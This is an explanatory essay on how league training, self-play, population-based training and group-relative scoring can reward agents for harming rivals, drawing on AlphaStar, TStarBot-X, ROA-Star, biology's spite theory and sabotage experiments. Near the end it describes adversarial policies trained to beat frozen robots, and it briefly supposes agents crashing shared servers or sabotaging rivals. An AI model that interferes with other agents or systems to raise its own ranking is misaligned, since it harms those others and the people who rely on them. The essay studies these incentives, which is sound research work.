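# Relative fitness and opponent interference in league and self-play training

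## How do self-play and league training score their agents?

Self-play trains a game-playing program, or agent, through games against copies of itself. League training extends this to a pool of several agents that learn at the same time, with frozen copies of their earlier versions kept as opponents. Each learner improves by playing whichever agents are in the pool at the time. Self-play produced programs with superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, and league training produced AlphaStar, which reached the top human rank at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Researchers still work with these methods. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses self-play and its variants for drones that catch a moving target in a net, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several projects that train language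 models by self-play.

Self-play and league training score an agent by its results against opponents, so the score depends on how well the opponents play as well as on the agent's own skill. If the agent starts to win more often, it may have improved or its opponents may have got worse, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Relative fitness is a score, or a chance of survival, that depends on how an agent performs compared with the others. If a rival's failure counts as much as an agent's own success, training might reward interference, meaning any action that lowers a rival's performance, whether or not it also raises the agent's own. How serious this risk is depends on where in training the agents are compared.

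### Learning from match results

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations, to raise its expected total reward. In a game, the natural reward is the result, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An agent that wins six games in ten averages +0.2 per game, and one that wins eight averages +0.6. A win counts as +1 whether the opponent blundered or defended well.

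The opponent is part of the learner's environment, and it makes learning harder because it keeps changing. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the main ways of choosing opponents. In plain self-play, the agent plays its own latest version, so the opponent is always well matched. But the agent can forget how to beat its earlier versions, as *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post about its StarCraft agent, explains. Fictitious self-play instead draws opponents evenly from all past versions, so the fifth version plays each of its four predecessors in a quarter of its games.

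### Payoffs, equilibria and ratings

A payoff matrix lists what a player gets for each pairing of strategies. For rock-paper-scissors it looks like this, with the row player's payoff in each cell:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The column player's payoffs are the same numbers with opposite signs, so the two players' payoffs always add to zero, which is what "zero-sum" means. In a general-sum game the players can gain or lose together. A standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each choose to confess or to lie. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a lone confessor serves one year and the liar eight. If both confess they serve seven years each, and if both lie they serve two each. Whatever the other suspect does, confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence by one year and lengthens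 the other's by six. In a zero-sum game those two figures would have to be equal. Here they differ, so one can ask separately how much a choice helps the chooser and how much it harms the other player.

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against what the others are doing. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, with u_i for player i's payoff, π_i for its strategy and π_−i for everyone else's, the starred strategies are an equilibrium if

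u_i(π_i\*, π_−i\*) ≥ u_i(π_i, π_−i\*) for every player i and every alternative π_i.

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both suspects to confess, although both would be better off if they both lied. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, since an opponent can exploit any bias towards one move.

The strategies in a payoff matrix can be whole trained agents as well as single moves. A league keeps this kind of matrix, in which each entry is the rate at which one agent beats another.

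A matrix with hundreds of rows is hard to read, so researchers often summarise it as one number per agent, usually an Elo rating. The gap between two ratings predicts the result. In the standard formula, which comes from chess, a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76 per cent. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. If the most a player can take is 32 points, a common setting, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

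Elo ratings have no fixed zero point. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that adding the same amount to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. The ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose three agents play a round robin, one always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. Each wins one match and loses one, so all three get the same rating. If a second scissors agent joins, rock beats both scissors agents and loses to paper, so it wins two matches in three, while paper wins only one in three. Rock now has the highest Elo rating and paper the lowest, though neither has changed how it plays.

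The effect also occurs outside toy cases. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes how near-copies of an agent can shift the ratings of a pool. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that, in games where A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair meets. An agent's Elo can therefore rise because it plays better, because its rivals play worse, or because the pool contains different agents.

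### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) compares agents at a different level. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to tune hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that govern how a network learns. Agents train in parallel, each with its own settings, and the procedure periodically measures each agent's performance. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, this measure was the agent's average reward over its last ten episodes.

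In one version of the method, an agent in the bottom 20 per cent replaces its network and settings with those of a random agent from the top 20 per cent. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 and resumes training. In another version, each agent compares itself with one randomly chosen agent and copies it if that agent has the better score. Jaderberg and colleagues call the copying step "exploit", but it is unrelated to the exploiters in AlphaStar's league.

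*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) uses the biological term "fitness" for the measure and describes an agent as copying another when its fitness is low compared with its peers. Agents are compared this way even when they never interact. Many of the original experiments used single-player Atari games, where an agent's score doesn't depend on the other agents but its survival does. In a population of ten, the bottom fifth is two agents, so an agent in ninth place with 4,000 points loses its network. If the eighth-place agent had dropped from 4,200 points to 3,800, the agent with 4,000 points would have kept its network.

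### AlphaStar's league

In the two-player version of the strategy game StarCraft II, each side gathers resources, builds an army and loses when it has no buildings left. AlphaStar placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the rules of the league that trained AlphaStar.

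DeepMind's StarCraft II league trained twelve agents at once for 44 days. For each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), it had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The league's purpose was to produce main agents that could beat every opponent. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. In an ablation test, the league was harder to exploit with the exploiters than without them. DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing flaws in their game rather than by trying to beat every opponent.

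All twelve agents started from networks trained to imitate people using 971,000 recorded games. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent into the league, creating almost 900 copies by the end. Vinyals and colleagues call these copies "players".

AlphaStar's agents received a reward at the end of each match: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. The reward was not discounted over time, so a slow win counted as much as a quick one. Main agents also received pseudo-rewards for following a strategy sampled from human games, such as a particular order of buildings. Each type of pseudo-reward was active a quarter of the time. A further penalty applied whenever an agent's choices drifted from those of the imitation network. None of these extra terms depended on how a rival was doing, but they mean that human players, as well as competition, influenced AlphaStar's style of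 play.

Next comes the choice of opponents. Fictitious self-play would sample evenly from all past players, but Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, notes the drawback that many games then go to much weaker opponents, from whom there is little to learn. AlphaStar's answer was prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). A central coordinator kept a running estimate of the payoff matrix. For a learner A and a set 𝒞 of candidate opponents, the chance of drawing a given opponent B was

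P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_{C∈𝒞} f(P[A beats C]),

where f is a weighting function that turns a win rate into a priority. Vinyals and colleagues used two of them:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The default, f_hard, favours the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger p strengthens that preference. The alternative, f_var, favours opponents near the learner's own level. For example, if p is 2 and a learner beats player X in 90 per cent of games, Y in 50 per cent and Z in 20 per cent, the weights under f_hard are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, with a total of 0.90. Under f_var they are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, with a total of 0.50. Dividing each weight by its total gives the probability of selecting that opponent.

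| Opponent | Learner's win rate | Even sampling | f_hard (p = 2) | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 33.3% | 1.1% | 18% |
| Y | 50% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 50% |
| Z | 20% | 33.3% | 71.1% | 32% |

The weighting changes the learner's effective objective. Uniform sampling pushes up its average win rate, while f_hard comes closer to pushing up its win rate against its worst matchup. If an agent always beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth, its average win rate is 99 per cent, and uniform sampling would match it with the opponent that beats it in one game in a hundred. Under f_hard it would play that opponent in every game, because opponents it always beats have a weight of zero.

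The three roles differed in whom they played, in when a copy joined the league, and in what happened to the agent afterwards:

| Role | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP over all past players; 15% PFSP over forgotten main players and past main exploiters | At fixed intervals | Carries on; never resets |
| League exploiter (6) | PFSP over all past players | On beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or at a timeout | 25% chance of a reset |
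| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, with past versions of them as a stepping stone | On beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or at a timeout | Always resets |

"Self-play" in this league meant games among the current main agents of all three races. A "forgotten" player is a past main player that the agent can no longer beat. If there were no forgotten players and no strong exploiters, the 15 per cent share went to self-play, which then made up half of the agent's games. Struggling main agents switched from f_hard to f_var.

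A new main exploiter could lose nearly every game to the current main agents and so learn nothing. To avoid this, half of the time, and if its chance of winning was below 20 per cent, it played past versions of the main agents instead, with f_var as the weighting. Resetting an agent returns it to the imitation network, from which it trains again, perhaps towards exploiting a different weakness.

### Where the other agents come in

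Other members of a league can affect an agent through its match results, the choice of its opponents, and the rules for copying, resetting or replacing agents. These influences work differently, and AlphaStar had them to very different degrees, but a phrase like "competitive selection pressure" makes them easy to conflate.

The most direct score is the match result. One side's +1 is the other's −1, so a win earns the same score whether the agent played better or made its opponent play worse. The learning algorithm uses this score to make whatever reliably leads to wins more likely in later matches. Outside tests are useful because results within the league cannot separate an agent's improvement from its rivals' decline. Vinyals and colleagues tested their agents against human opponents on Battle.net, the game's online service, and against 17 strategies that they kept out of the league. The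 main agents did better against the held-out strategies as training went on, so their progress did not come only from weaker rivals.

Matchmaking affects a learner's average reward indirectly, by changing which opponents it plays. With f_hard as the weighting, the learner in the example wins about 29 per cent of its training games, because most of them are against Z. Suppose an exploiter elsewhere in the league gives rise to a fourth player, W, that the learner never beats. W's weight is 1, so the total rises from 0.90 to 1.90 and W takes up 53 per cent of the learner's games. Leaving draws aside, the learner's win rate falls to about 14 per cent and its average reward from −0.42 to −0.72, without any change in how it plays. Fitness of this kind is endogenous, meaning that it changes with the make-up and behaviour of the population. But the learner is still rewarded only for winning the current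 match, not for getting an easier schedule.

AlphaStar and PBT differ in their rules for keeping and discarding agents. AlphaStar never culled its main agents or replaced a weak one with a copy of a strong one. A main agent on a long losing run would have kept its network and continued training against easier opponents. Exploiters did have their networks reset, but not specifically for poor performance. A main exploiter was reset after it beat all three main agents or ran out of time, while a league exploiter had a one-in-four chance of being reset. The rules included no procedure for removing frozen players. If a learner always beat a frozen player, that player dropped out of the learner's PFSP games under f_hard, but this had no effect on the frozen player, which was no longer learning.

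An earlier version of the league was somewhat closer to PBT. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar*, which has the same main title as the October one, describes a league in which new competitors branched off from existing ones, so an agent could have descendants, but the original competitors stayed in the league in frozen form. The final agent came from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of competitors that is hardest to exploit.

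In PBT, by contrast, a low-ranked agent's network is replaced with a copy of a stronger one. Where members of the population also play one another, as in the Quake III Arena population that Zhang and colleagues describe, a rival's defeat can affect both the match result and the ranking that decides whose network survives. PBT is therefore more useful than AlphaStar for studying whether training favours agents that shape their rivals' survival, while AlphaStar's league is better for studying what agents learn from the match result alone.

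League training taught agents, among other things, to hinder their opponents. DeepMind reports that league agents came to sacrifice two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. This looks like what AI safety researchers call an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. It is much less clear whether it has anything to do with power-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping the means to achieve a wide range of goals, beyond what the present task needs. The task in StarCraft is to destroy everything the opponent has built, so it is hard to say what an agent would have to do to a rival before its behaviour was evidence of anything more than playing to win.

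## When does a score that depends on others reward harming them?

Harming a rival can raise an agent's score even when the harm brings the agent no direct benefit. For this to happen, the score must compare the agent with the rival, so that the rival's loss counts in the agent's favour, and the agent must be able to cause that loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the harm is only a by-product. Confessing lengthens the other suspect's sentence, but it benefits the confessor because it shortens their own.

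A league match meets both conditions. The two agents act on the same map, where each can attack the other, and one side's defeat is the other's victory.

Much language model training compares answers that cannot affect one another. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average and usually divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose four answers to a maths problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so each correct answer is 0.5 above it. If the second answer were wrong, the average would fall to 0.25 and the first answer would be 0.75 above it. The first answer therefore gets more reward when the second fails, but it cannot make the second fail, because the model generates them separately and a checker marks each on its own.

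A score that compares answers within a group rewards harming other members when one answer can lower another's score. This could happen if the group's members worked in a shared folder or if a judge read the answers side by side.

| | Agent can affect the rival's score | Agent cannot affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Score compares agent with rival | League match; ranked round-robin tournament | GRPO; population-based training on single-player Atari games |
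| Score is the agent's own payoff only | Prisoner's Dilemma, scored by one's own sentence | One agent learning alone |

### How much harm pays for itself?

Suppose there are N agents and each one's score is its lead over the average of the others. With x_i for agent i's own payoff, the lead is

L_i = x_i − (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} x_j.

Now let agent i pay a cost c to cut one rival's payoff by d. Its own payoff falls by c. The rivals' total falls by d, so their average falls by d/(N − 1). The lead changes by

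ΔL_i = −c + d/(N − 1),

which is positive only if

d > c(N − 1).

When this condition holds, the agent's score goes up even though the agent is worse off in absolute terms, so the score rewards spite. The condition is the same if the average includes the agent itself, as in GRPO, because including it only multiplies every lead by (N − 1)/N.

AlphaStar's league gives a sense of scale, with 12 learning agents and almost 900 saved copies, though AlphaStar did not score its agents by their lead. The last column below is for an agent that gives up 1 point to lower a rival's score by 50.

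| Number of agents (N) | Harm needed for each point of cost | Change in lead if c = 1 and d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 1 | +49 |
| 12 | more than 11 | +3.5 |
| 900 | more than 899 | −0.9 |

Harming a rival becomes less rewarding as the number of agents grows, because only the attacker gives up points to attack, while the bystanders share the benefit. If the attacker loses c points and the victim loses d, each bystander's lead rises by (c + d)/(N − 1). With twelve agents, each of the ten bystanders gains about 4.6 points of lead and the attacker gains 3.5, so an agent would do better to let another one attack.

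The condition assumes that the harm falls on one rival and that the score is a lead over the average. If one action lowers every rival's score by d points, the rivals' average also falls by d. The action then increases the agent's lead whenever d is greater than c, the agent's own loss, however many agents there are. For example, an agent might be able to crash a server that all its rivals depend on.

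When agents are ranked, the benefit of harming a rival also depends on which rival it is. In the earlier population of ten, the ninth-placed agent has 4,000 points to the eighth's 4,200 and is due to lose its network. Suppose the ninth could give up 50 points to reduce the eighth's score by 300. If agents were scored on their lead over the average, this would hurt the ninth, since 300 is less than 50 × 9. Under ranking, the ninth would finish with 3,950 points to the eighth's 3,900 and keep its network. The Atari agents had no way to do this.

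### Why a two-player match is different

In a match where a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, an agent that hinders its opponent gains as much reward as the opponent loses. Suppose a manoeuvre raises the agent's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. Its average reward rises from 0 to +0.2, and its opponent's falls from 0 to −0.2. In the notation above, the harm d is 0.2 and the cost c is −0.2, where the negative sign means that the agent gains.

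Spite means harming another without raising one's own absolute payoff, so hindering an opponent is not spiteful when it makes an agent more likely to win a match it is rewarded for winning. An agent would learn to do this from its own match results alone, without any ranking or comparison across the population.

This holds for a narrow class of games, which the essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* calls "completely adversarial", meaning that no possible outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In a two-player game of this kind, the players' interests are exactly opposed. With three or more players they need not be, even if all the payoffs add to zero. The essay points out that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander whose payoff is minus the total of the two suspects'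 payoffs, but the suspects can still gain together by both lying. A free-for-all among many agents may therefore be zero-sum and still leave room for alliances, or for harm that helps only third parties.

The essay also warns against confusing payoffs with resources. AlphaStar's agents were rewarded for winning, not for keeping units, so a sacrifice that makes a win more likely benefits the attacker even if it loses more units than it destroys. If units were counted as the payoff, the agents' sacrifice of two Oracles could look like spite in a population of two.

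### Spite in small populations

Biologists arrived at the condition d > c(N − 1) long before anyone trained a league. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether natural selection could favour an animal that harmed itself in order to harm another more. His rule for social behaviour is that a trait spreads if

−C + RB > 0,

where C is the cost to the animal that acts, B is the effect on the recipient, and R is their genetic relatedness. If the behaviour is costly and harmful, C is positive and B is negative, so it can spread only if R is negative too.

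Relatedness can be negative because it is measured against the population average. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) sets out the algebra. An animal's relatedness to itself is 1. If the average over the whole population, including itself, is zero, then its relatedness to the other N − 1 animals must average −1/(N − 1). Substituting this into Hamilton's rule, with d as the size of the harm, gives −c + d/(N − 1) > 0, the same condition as before.

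A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, natural selection keeps out a rare mutant that uses a different one. The standard theory assumed an infinite population, in which one animal cannot noticeably change how well its competitors do. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to finite populations and found that stable strategies are then "spiteful", meaning that players act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

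Patel and colleagues accept the arithmetic but object to the word "spite". They consider indiscriminate harm in a small population selfish, because the animal that causes it benefits. Suppose twelve animals compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation, and one of them gives up a single surviving offspring to destroy eleven of a rival's. If all twelve animals are equally likely to fill the twelve empty places, the attacker gets one back on average and breaks even. If it destroys more than eleven, it ends up with more surviving offspring than it started with. True spite, they argue, requires an animal to pick out victims that are less closely related to it than the bystanders are, so that the benefit goes to its kin.

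Patel and colleagues apply this to an older model of "super-territories", in which animals hold more land than they need and so keep others out. The stable territory size in the model is 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a measures how much holding land reduces an animal's fertility. Halving the population therefore doubles the territory. Earlier work had called holding the extra land spite. Patel and colleagues derive the same territory size, but find that it evolves only because it directly benefits the animal that holds the land.

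The disagreement is about what counts as the agent's payoff. Giving up points to hurt a rival is spite if the payoff is the points the agent earns in a game, but self-interested if the payoff is the survival of its network in a population with a fixed number of places. Both descriptions can be true of the same training run. Neither implies that the agent has a spiteful preference, meaning that it wants the rival to fail as an end in itself.

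### Sabotage under rank-based pay

This problem also arises in workplaces. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, the economist Lazear (1989) asked why firms often keep pay differences small, even though this may disappoint their better workers. He argued that when rewards depend on comparisons between workers, smaller differences reduce uncooperative behaviour that damages the firm.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, work through a simple version with three workers. The one with the highest output wins a large prize, and the other two get a smaller one. Each worker chooses a level of effort e, which raises their own output and costs e²/70, and a level of sabotage s, which lowers both rivals' output and costs s²/20. Luck also affects output. With the amount of luck in their model, one more unit of either effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120.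 If Δ is the gap between the prizes, a worker should add sabotage until the expected gain from one more unit, Δ/120, equals its extra cost, s/10. This gives

s\* = Δ/12.

The same reasoning gives e\* = 7Δ/24 for effort. A prize gap of 96 should produce 8 units of sabotage and 28 of effort. Both should double if the gap doubles, and both should be zero if there is no gap.

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested whether sabotage rises with the prize gap in an experiment with 336 students over 30 rounds. It did, but only about half as steeply as predicted. In the main version of the experiment, sabotage averaged 11.0 when pay depended on rank and 5.7 when everyone got the same wage, even though the model predicts no sabotage under equal wages. So a good deal of the sabotage had some cause other than the prize. The comparison is imperfect because students playing the employer chose the pay scheme.

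Harbring and Irlenbusch also report that the number of competitors had almost no effect on behaviour in their earlier experiments. This is compatible with the rule that spite becomes less worthwhile as the number of competitors grows. Sabotage in those experiments reduced the output of all the rivals at once, so adding more rivals did not weaken its effect.

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) comes closer to separating the effect of comparing people's scores from the effect of letting them change each other's scores. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent half an hour addressing and stuffing envelopes. Each student then counted the envelopes in each of the others' boxes and rated their quality. A US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result did the same. All the students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. The four versions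 of the experiment varied whether the top producer also won $25 and whether the other students' reports affected anyone's pay.

Without the bonus, it made no significant difference whether the reports counted, so Carpenter and colleagues combined those two versions. The figures are average envelopes per person, adjusted for quality:

| Version | Letter carrier's figure | Other students' figure | Difference |
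|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 11.1 | 11.7 | +0.6 |
| $25 bonus, students' reports ignored | 12.3 | 11.3 | −1.0 |
| $25 bonus, students' reports used | 9.6 | 7.6 | −2.0 |

Students marked one another down most when they were competing for the bonus and their reports could affect who won it. The two-envelope difference was statistically strong. The one-envelope difference in the middle row was weaker (p = 0.09), but it suggests that competition alone may make people less generous, even when they have nothing to gain by it. The small generosity in the top row could be due to chance.

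The students lost nothing by lying, so a purely self-interested competitor should have reported an envelope count of zero for all seven rivals. They reported zero for a rival only nine times. An agent trained only on the score might not show the same restraint.

The threat of sabotage also reduced actual output. Students competing for the bonus produced an average of 14.8 envelopes, before adjusting for quality, when the others' reports didn't count and 12.3 when they did. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop in quality-adjusted output to students who produced less because they expected the others to misreport their work. Somebody still won the bonus in every session, so a ranking alone would not have shown that the whole group was doing worse.

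### Ranking agents without rewarding spite

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld raises the same problem for tournaments between programs in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. These tournaments are usually round robins, in which every program plays every other and the organisers rank them by total payoff. The best known are the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which made the strategy "tit for tat" famous.

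Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which programs sometimes get the chance to remove 100 points from an opponent's score, without losing any points themselves and without the opponent being able to detect it. A program designed only to maximize its own points would have no reason to do this, but one designed to maximize its rank always would, since the opponent might drop below it. It would even give up a small amount of its own payoff to do so.

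He guesses that the effect in past tournaments was fairly small, because the plain Prisoner's Dilemma offers few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself. Richer games, he suspects, would offer more. The effect also depends on the number of entrants. A contest between two is fully zero-sum, but in a large field a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a serious rival. Even in a large field, if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and they can recognise each other, their games are in effect zero-sum, and N in the condition above is 2.

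Ideally, organisers would reward each entrant in proportion to the points it earns. Oesterheld thinks this is impractical for human competitors, partly because much of the reward is prestige, which organisers can't control, and partly because it would pay people just for entering. This is easier in training because the reward is only a number that the designers choose. An agent trained on its own payoff in a general-sum game has no reason to give up some of that payoff to lower a rival's, unless some later step ranks the agents and keeps the best.

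When a ranking is needed, Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Each program plays every program in the other group and none in its own. The organisers then rank each program only against the others in its own group. A program can hurt the opponents it plays, but doing so doesn't improve its rank, and it never plays the programs it is ranked against.

Splitting the entrants gives less information about each program. With 40 entrants, a round robin tests each program against 39 opponents, while an even split tests it against 20 (Oesterheld's figure is 19). If the opponents are a random sample, halving their number makes the estimate of a program's average payoff about 40 per cent noisier. Outsiders could also undo the split. Anyone with the programs could run a full round robin and publish a single ranking, and people might even use the published scores to compare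 the two groups' winners. Entrants who expected this would again have a reason to be spiteful. The organisers could publish only the order within each group, but then nobody could tell a narrow win from a wide one.

The method works for games in which a program can do well without its opponent doing badly. It would not stop agents hindering one another in StarCraft, because an agent in group A would still have to beat its opponents in group B, partly by weakening them. A split would remove only the additional reward for pushing a rival down the ranking. It might not remove even that if the agents were still learning, since an agent in group A could change how its opponents in group B later played against the rest of group A.

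## What do exploiter agents do to the agents they beat?

AlphaStar's exploiters did not receive the main agents' extra rewards for following human strategies. They were trained only to win, apart from the penalty for drifting from the imitation network.

Exploiters help the league improve, but they aren't rewarded for doing so. DeepMind compares them to friends who help someone practise, and PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* quotes the team as saying that exploiters "take one for the team". Unlike such a friend, who wants the other person to improve, a main exploiter loses reward when a main agent fixes a flaw, because that agent becomes harder to beat. The exploiter gives up only breadth. It can have a terrible record against the rest of the league without losing reward, since it never has to play them.

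### How an exploiter's win trains its target

Exploiter agents help the agents they beat through the league's rules for saving copies and choosing opponents. Suppose a main exploiter finds an early attack that wins 80 per cent of its games against each of the main agents. That is above the 70 per cent threshold for saving a copy, so the league adds a frozen copy of the exploiter to the past players that the main agents train against.

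A main agent beats this copy in only 20 per cent of games, so under f_hard with p = 2 it meets the copy 64 times as often as a past player it beats in 90 per cent. The learning algorithm makes the choices that led to the main agent's losses less likely. Once the main agent beats the copy in 90 per cent of games too, it meets the two equally often, and more of its games are against other opponents.

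One flaw of this kind was a gap in a wall. StarCraft players often arrange their buildings as a barrier with a small opening that a single unit can block. *We spoke to Google about their AI* reports that a professional player showed Rock Paper Shotgun a match in which AlphaStar did this. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, attributed the behaviour to ordinary reinforcement learning but "especially" to the exploiters.

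### Did exploiters make AlphaStar stronger?

Vinyals and colleagues tested what the exploiters added by training smaller leagues on a single map, with Protoss playing only Protoss. They then rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents:

| League | Main agents' Elo |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 |
| With main exploiters | 1693 |
| With main exploiters and league exploiters | 1824 |

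Each type of exploiter raised the rating. The test opponents included the 17 held-out strategies and 20 early league exploiters from a full training run, so some of the gain may reflect practice against exploiters rather than better play in general.

Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, using a measure called relative population performance. Imagine two leagues, A and B, that each send out a mixture of their agents. If P is the matrix of rates at which A's agents beat B's, and p_A and p_B are the mixtures at the Nash equilibrium, league A's score is

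RPP = p_Aᵀ P p_B,

which is A's expected win rate at that equilibrium. A single strong agent does not guarantee a high score, because the other league may contain an agent that counters it. The scores in AlphaStar's test ranged from 6 to 62 per cent.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, cite both measures as evidence that league exploiters brought a further improvement. But they suspect that the same number of extra games against the main agent's own past versions would have helped about as much. If that conjecture is right, the benefit may have come largely from additional practice rather than exploitation.

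During the 44-day run, the main exploiters' performance got worse. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but it could also mean that the exploiters were no longer searching well enough. Each main exploiter had to start again from the imitation network and had a limited number of steps to beat an opponent that had never stopped training, so it could miss a flaw that was still there. Two later StarCraft projects at Tencent suggest that exploiters do miss such flaws.

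### When exploiters cannot keep up

Han and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaStar's design with far less computing power; AlphaStar's league went through training data about 50 times as fast. Their agent, TStarBot-X, played one race (Zerg) on one map. They first built a league in AlphaStar's style, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, almost all the agents were building the same few types of unit. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the problem got worse as training continued.

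Han and colleagues responded by giving exploiters better starting points. "Specific exploiters" began from one of six imitation networks, each tuned on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy. "Evolutionary exploiters" began from whichever past exploiter had the best record against the main agent. A third type began from a past exploiter that won between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, to give the main agent opponents near its own level. Agents in the new league used a much wider range of units than those in the copied one. After 33 days of training, the main agent played three ranked human players and lost only one game.

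Stronger exploiters brought a different problem, which Han and colleagues describe as overfitting to a strong exploiter. For a time, one exploiter in the league walled off its base and then quickly built Mutalisks, which are flying units. The main agent learned to build anti-air defences whenever it saw an opponent's wall, before any sign of an air attack. This was sensible against that exploiter but could waste resources against any other opponent that built a wall. So an exploiter's wins do not always make its target better in general, because the target learns to beat that exploiter.

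Huang, Wu and colleagues presented the second project, ROA-Star, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They trained their own version of AlphaStar for ten days and found that its exploiters gradually became unable to beat the main agent. Their explanation is that an exploiter searching freely through every possible strategy is less and less likely to find one that works against a strong opponent.

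ROA-Star assigned strategies to some of its exploiters. One group started as copies of the latest main agent, and each exploiter practised a single strategy that the main agent already won with, to find small errors in how the main agent controlled its units. Another group started from the imitation network and learned strategies that the main agent carried out badly, in case it also had trouble defending against them. Besides the reward for winning, both groups received extra reward for following their assigned strategies, regardless of whether the main agent improved.

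Huang and colleagues then played the main agents from both leagues against every agent in the two leagues:

| After ten days of training | AlphaStar, as rebuilt by Huang and colleagues | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against the worst opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The rebuilt AlphaStar still had at least one opponent that beat it almost every time, even though its own exploiters no longer had an advantage over it. This is good evidence that a target can be vulnerable even when its exploiters fail. It is weaker evidence that directed exploiters work, because ROA-Star also trained its agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting. In shorter tests that separated these changes, the directed exploiters helped, and they made the main agent more robust than exploiters that practised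 randomly chosen strategies did.

The original AlphaStar also had flaws. Huang and colleagues found from its published games against people that Grandmaster players could beat it easily with a "cannon rush", in which a player builds gun turrets near the opponent's base early in the game. The 17 held-out strategies included a cannon rush, and the main agents had improved against the set as a whole.

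Three professional players, encouraged to look for weaknesses, also played ROA-Star 20 times each. ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games. Its win rate was highest at the start of each series and fell as the players learned how it played. ROA-Star was not learning during these games, so the players could keep trying different approaches against an opponent that stayed the same.

### Attacking an opponent that cannot learn

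An attacker can do the same with reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, then trained new agents to beat them. They call the frozen robot the victim and the new agent the adversary. Because the victim's policy never changes, the adversary only has to find a best response to one opponent.

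The contests included a football penalty, sumo wrestling, and a game in which one robot tries to run past another to a finish line. Each adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims.

In the running game, the blocking robot from the original self-play training won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversary won 86 per cent of the time without standing up. The adversary fell into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the adversary touching it.

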